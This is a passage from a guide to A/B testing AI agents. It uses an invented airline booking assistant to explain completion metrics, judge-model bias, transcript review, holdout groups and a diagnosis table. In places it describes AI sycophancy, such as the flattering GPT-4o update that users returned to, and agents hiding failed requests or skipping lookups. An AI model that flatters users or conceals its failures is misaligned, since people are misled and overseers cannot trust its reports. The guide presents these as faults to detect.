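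Usage is just as ambiguous for an agent. More messages per passenger may mean that people like the agent or that it misunderstands them. Return visits are less useful to an airline than to a search engine, because a passenger who comes back the next day may be fixing a problem with the same booking. The airline should count repeat contacts about the same booking separately and treat them as a bad sign.

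For a general chatbot, return visits have a different weakness, which is that people also return to an agent that flatters them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent, but it also watches whether they return. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users who tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update were more likely to come back to it daily. Someone who enjoys false praise may not notice anything wrong, unlike a searcher, who can usually see that results are bad.

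### The airline's results

After two weeks, the airline has 10,000 conversations per version. The figures are invented and replace those in earlier examples. For the first row, both versions replied to the same 1,000 stored requests, and the judge model compared their replies.

| Measure | Long | Short | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's preference | 58% | 42% | About 3 points either way |
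| Requests completed | 70% | 72% | Short ahead by 0.7 to 3.3 points |
| Median time to the complete answer | 9 s | 5 s | Negligible |
| Thumbs-up share, about 100 ratings each | 62% | 60% | About 13 points either way on the difference |

The judge's preference is too large to be chance, but it may be a preference for length. Before giving it any weight, the team would have to apply the length correction and see how much of the 16-point lead remains.

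The ratings are uninformative because the long version's true thumbs-up share could be anywhere from 11 points lower than the short version's to 15 points higher. It would be a mistake to report either "slightly better ratings for the long version" or "no difference in ratings".

Both versions are within the limit on slow waits, so the short version gets no extra credit for its four seconds.

That leaves completion, where the interval comes from the standard error of the difference:

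√(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000) = 0.0064

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.3 points around the 2-point difference. The short version therefore completes more requests according to the database, though the gain could be well under 2 points.

The result depends on counting abandoned chats as failures. Suppose 1,000 passengers left the long version without answering its question, and 300 left the short version partway through. If the airline had excluded those chats, the long version would have completed 7,000 of 9,000 requests (78%) and the short version 7,200 of 9,700 (74%). The long version would then have ranked higher, because more of its failures would have been excluded.

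So far the short version is winning under the written rule. But in live traffic, the database records that a booking changed, not whether the passenger wanted the change. The team therefore has people check 400 completed conversations drawn at random from each version. A question and a "yes" would reveal the long version even if its name were hidden, so the readers first see only the passenger's requests and the final booking, with the agent's messages and any bare confirmations removed. They read the full transcript later to find out what went wrong.

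They find wrong outcomes in 4 of the long version's 400 (1%) and 16 of the short version's 400 (4%). Even allowing for chance, the short version's rate is probably above the 2% gate. If the sample is typical, the short version left about 290 passengers with the wrong booking during the test, and the long version about 70. Subtracting these from the completed requests leaves completion rates of 69.3% for the long version and 69.1% for the short one, so the short version's gain disappears.

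Under the rule, the airline keeps the long version, but the results also suggest what to test next. The long version caught mistakes, but its confirmation step drove away passengers whom the short version retained. A third version could ask for confirmation in a single sentence, and only when a request has more than one reading or the change can't be undone. It would need its own test, with new passengers and a new sample of transcripts.

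A version that passes should still reach everyone gradually. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort after internal tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and the company reversed the change a month later. For changes that might make the agent less capable, Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs before its wider release.

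### When testers have doubts

Sometimes a version scores better on the metrics but experienced testers distrust it, as happened with the GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the update validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

The March version that OpenAI restored was also among the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. An A/B test between that version and the one it replaced could show which one people preferred, but not whether both flattered them too much, because comparing two versions doesn't reveal a fault they share. Testers can notice such a fault because they compare a message with what it should be.

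Testers can be wrong too. They know what changed, they use the product far more than most people, and they may dislike something because it is new. The team can check by asking them to name the fault, then having them mark it in a mix of 40 unlabelled transcripts from the two versions. If several testers independently mark the same messages, their doubt has a real basis, and someone can count how often the fault appears in a larger sample.

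A tester's doubt should count for more when the test couldn't have detected the problem. Passengers can judge whether a greeting is too chirpy, so one tester's dislike of it shouldn't outweigh the ratings of thousands of passengers. But if a tester suspects that the agent hides failed seat requests, good ratings don't rule that out, because passengers can't see those failures. The airline should then hold the release until it can measure the fault, since a week's delay does little harm compared with a month of passengers at the wrong gate.

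### Keeping a long-term holdout

A two-week test can't measure what people learn over months. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the search advertisements people see on Google change their willingness to click on them. They usually gave two groups different treatments for about three months, then gave both groups the same one. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had learned. This method measures the same carryover that spoils the next experiment. The work led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short-term tests might have supported showing more.

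Passengers might learn to ignore confirmations in the same way. Someone who has typed "yes" to ten correct summaries may not read the eleventh. The airline could follow the long version's users for several months and record what share of the agent's misreadings they correct. If that share falls, the confirmation is becoming less useful but still causing some users to abandon their chats.

A holdout group is a small random set of users who stay on the old version while everyone else gets new versions. Facebook has long kept one that sees no advertisements, and Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to study a random 0.5% of users over nine years. Collis explains in a presentation of that work that platforms keep such groups to measure the combined effect of many experiments.

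Agents change often enough to make this necessary. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025. If the airline releases five prompt changes that each gained two points in a test, the total gain is probably below ten points, because chance inflated some of the test results and the changes may interfere with each other.

Suppose the airline keeps 2% of passengers in a holdout group for six months. At its present traffic, that gives about 5,200 conversations, enough to measure the group's completion rate to within 1.3 points. The airline can also compare complaints, repeat contacts and wrong bookings. The holdout group should still receive security repairs and corrected fare rules, so that passengers don't get false information, such as a wrong baggage allowance.

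### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Software can do some of the checking. At Meta, an AI agent helps staff retrieve, validate and diagnose experiment results, but *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) leaves the launch decision with the people who ran the experiments.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
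| The judge prefers a version that completes fewer requests | The judge favours length or formatting; an extra question loses passengers | Judge again in plain text with a length correction; find where passengers leave |
| Completion rises, and so do wrong bookings | The check accepts any changed booking | Compare bookings with the passengers' own words |
| Completion rises and ratings fall | The agent reports unwelcome facts, or asks too much | Read low-rated chats, sorted by whether the request was resolved |
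| Ratings rise and completion doesn't | Flattery, hidden failures, or a new way of asking for ratings | Count unreported failures; check when and how each version asks; ask again after the flight |
| The first text comes sooner and the task finishes later | Filler, or answers that need follow-up questions | Time the first useful content and the finished task |
| Replies are faster and repeat contacts rise | The agent skips lookups or leaves out conditions | Compare tool calls for the same kinds of request |
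| Simulated users favour a version and passengers don't | Simulated users give full details and never leave | Compare opening messages, corrections and exits |
| Messages per passenger rise and completion falls | Passengers have to repeat themselves | Count messages per resolved request |
| A large early gain shrinks | Chance, or novelty | Finish the planned test; look at new passengers separately |
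| The groups differ in size | Faulty assignment or missing logs | Set the results aside and run an A/A test |
| All the numbers improve and testers object | No measure covers the fault, or testers dislike the change | Have testers mark unlabelled transcripts, then count the fault |
| Each release wins and the holdout does as well as everyone else | Lucky wins, or changes that cancel each other out | Remove the changes one at a time and test again |
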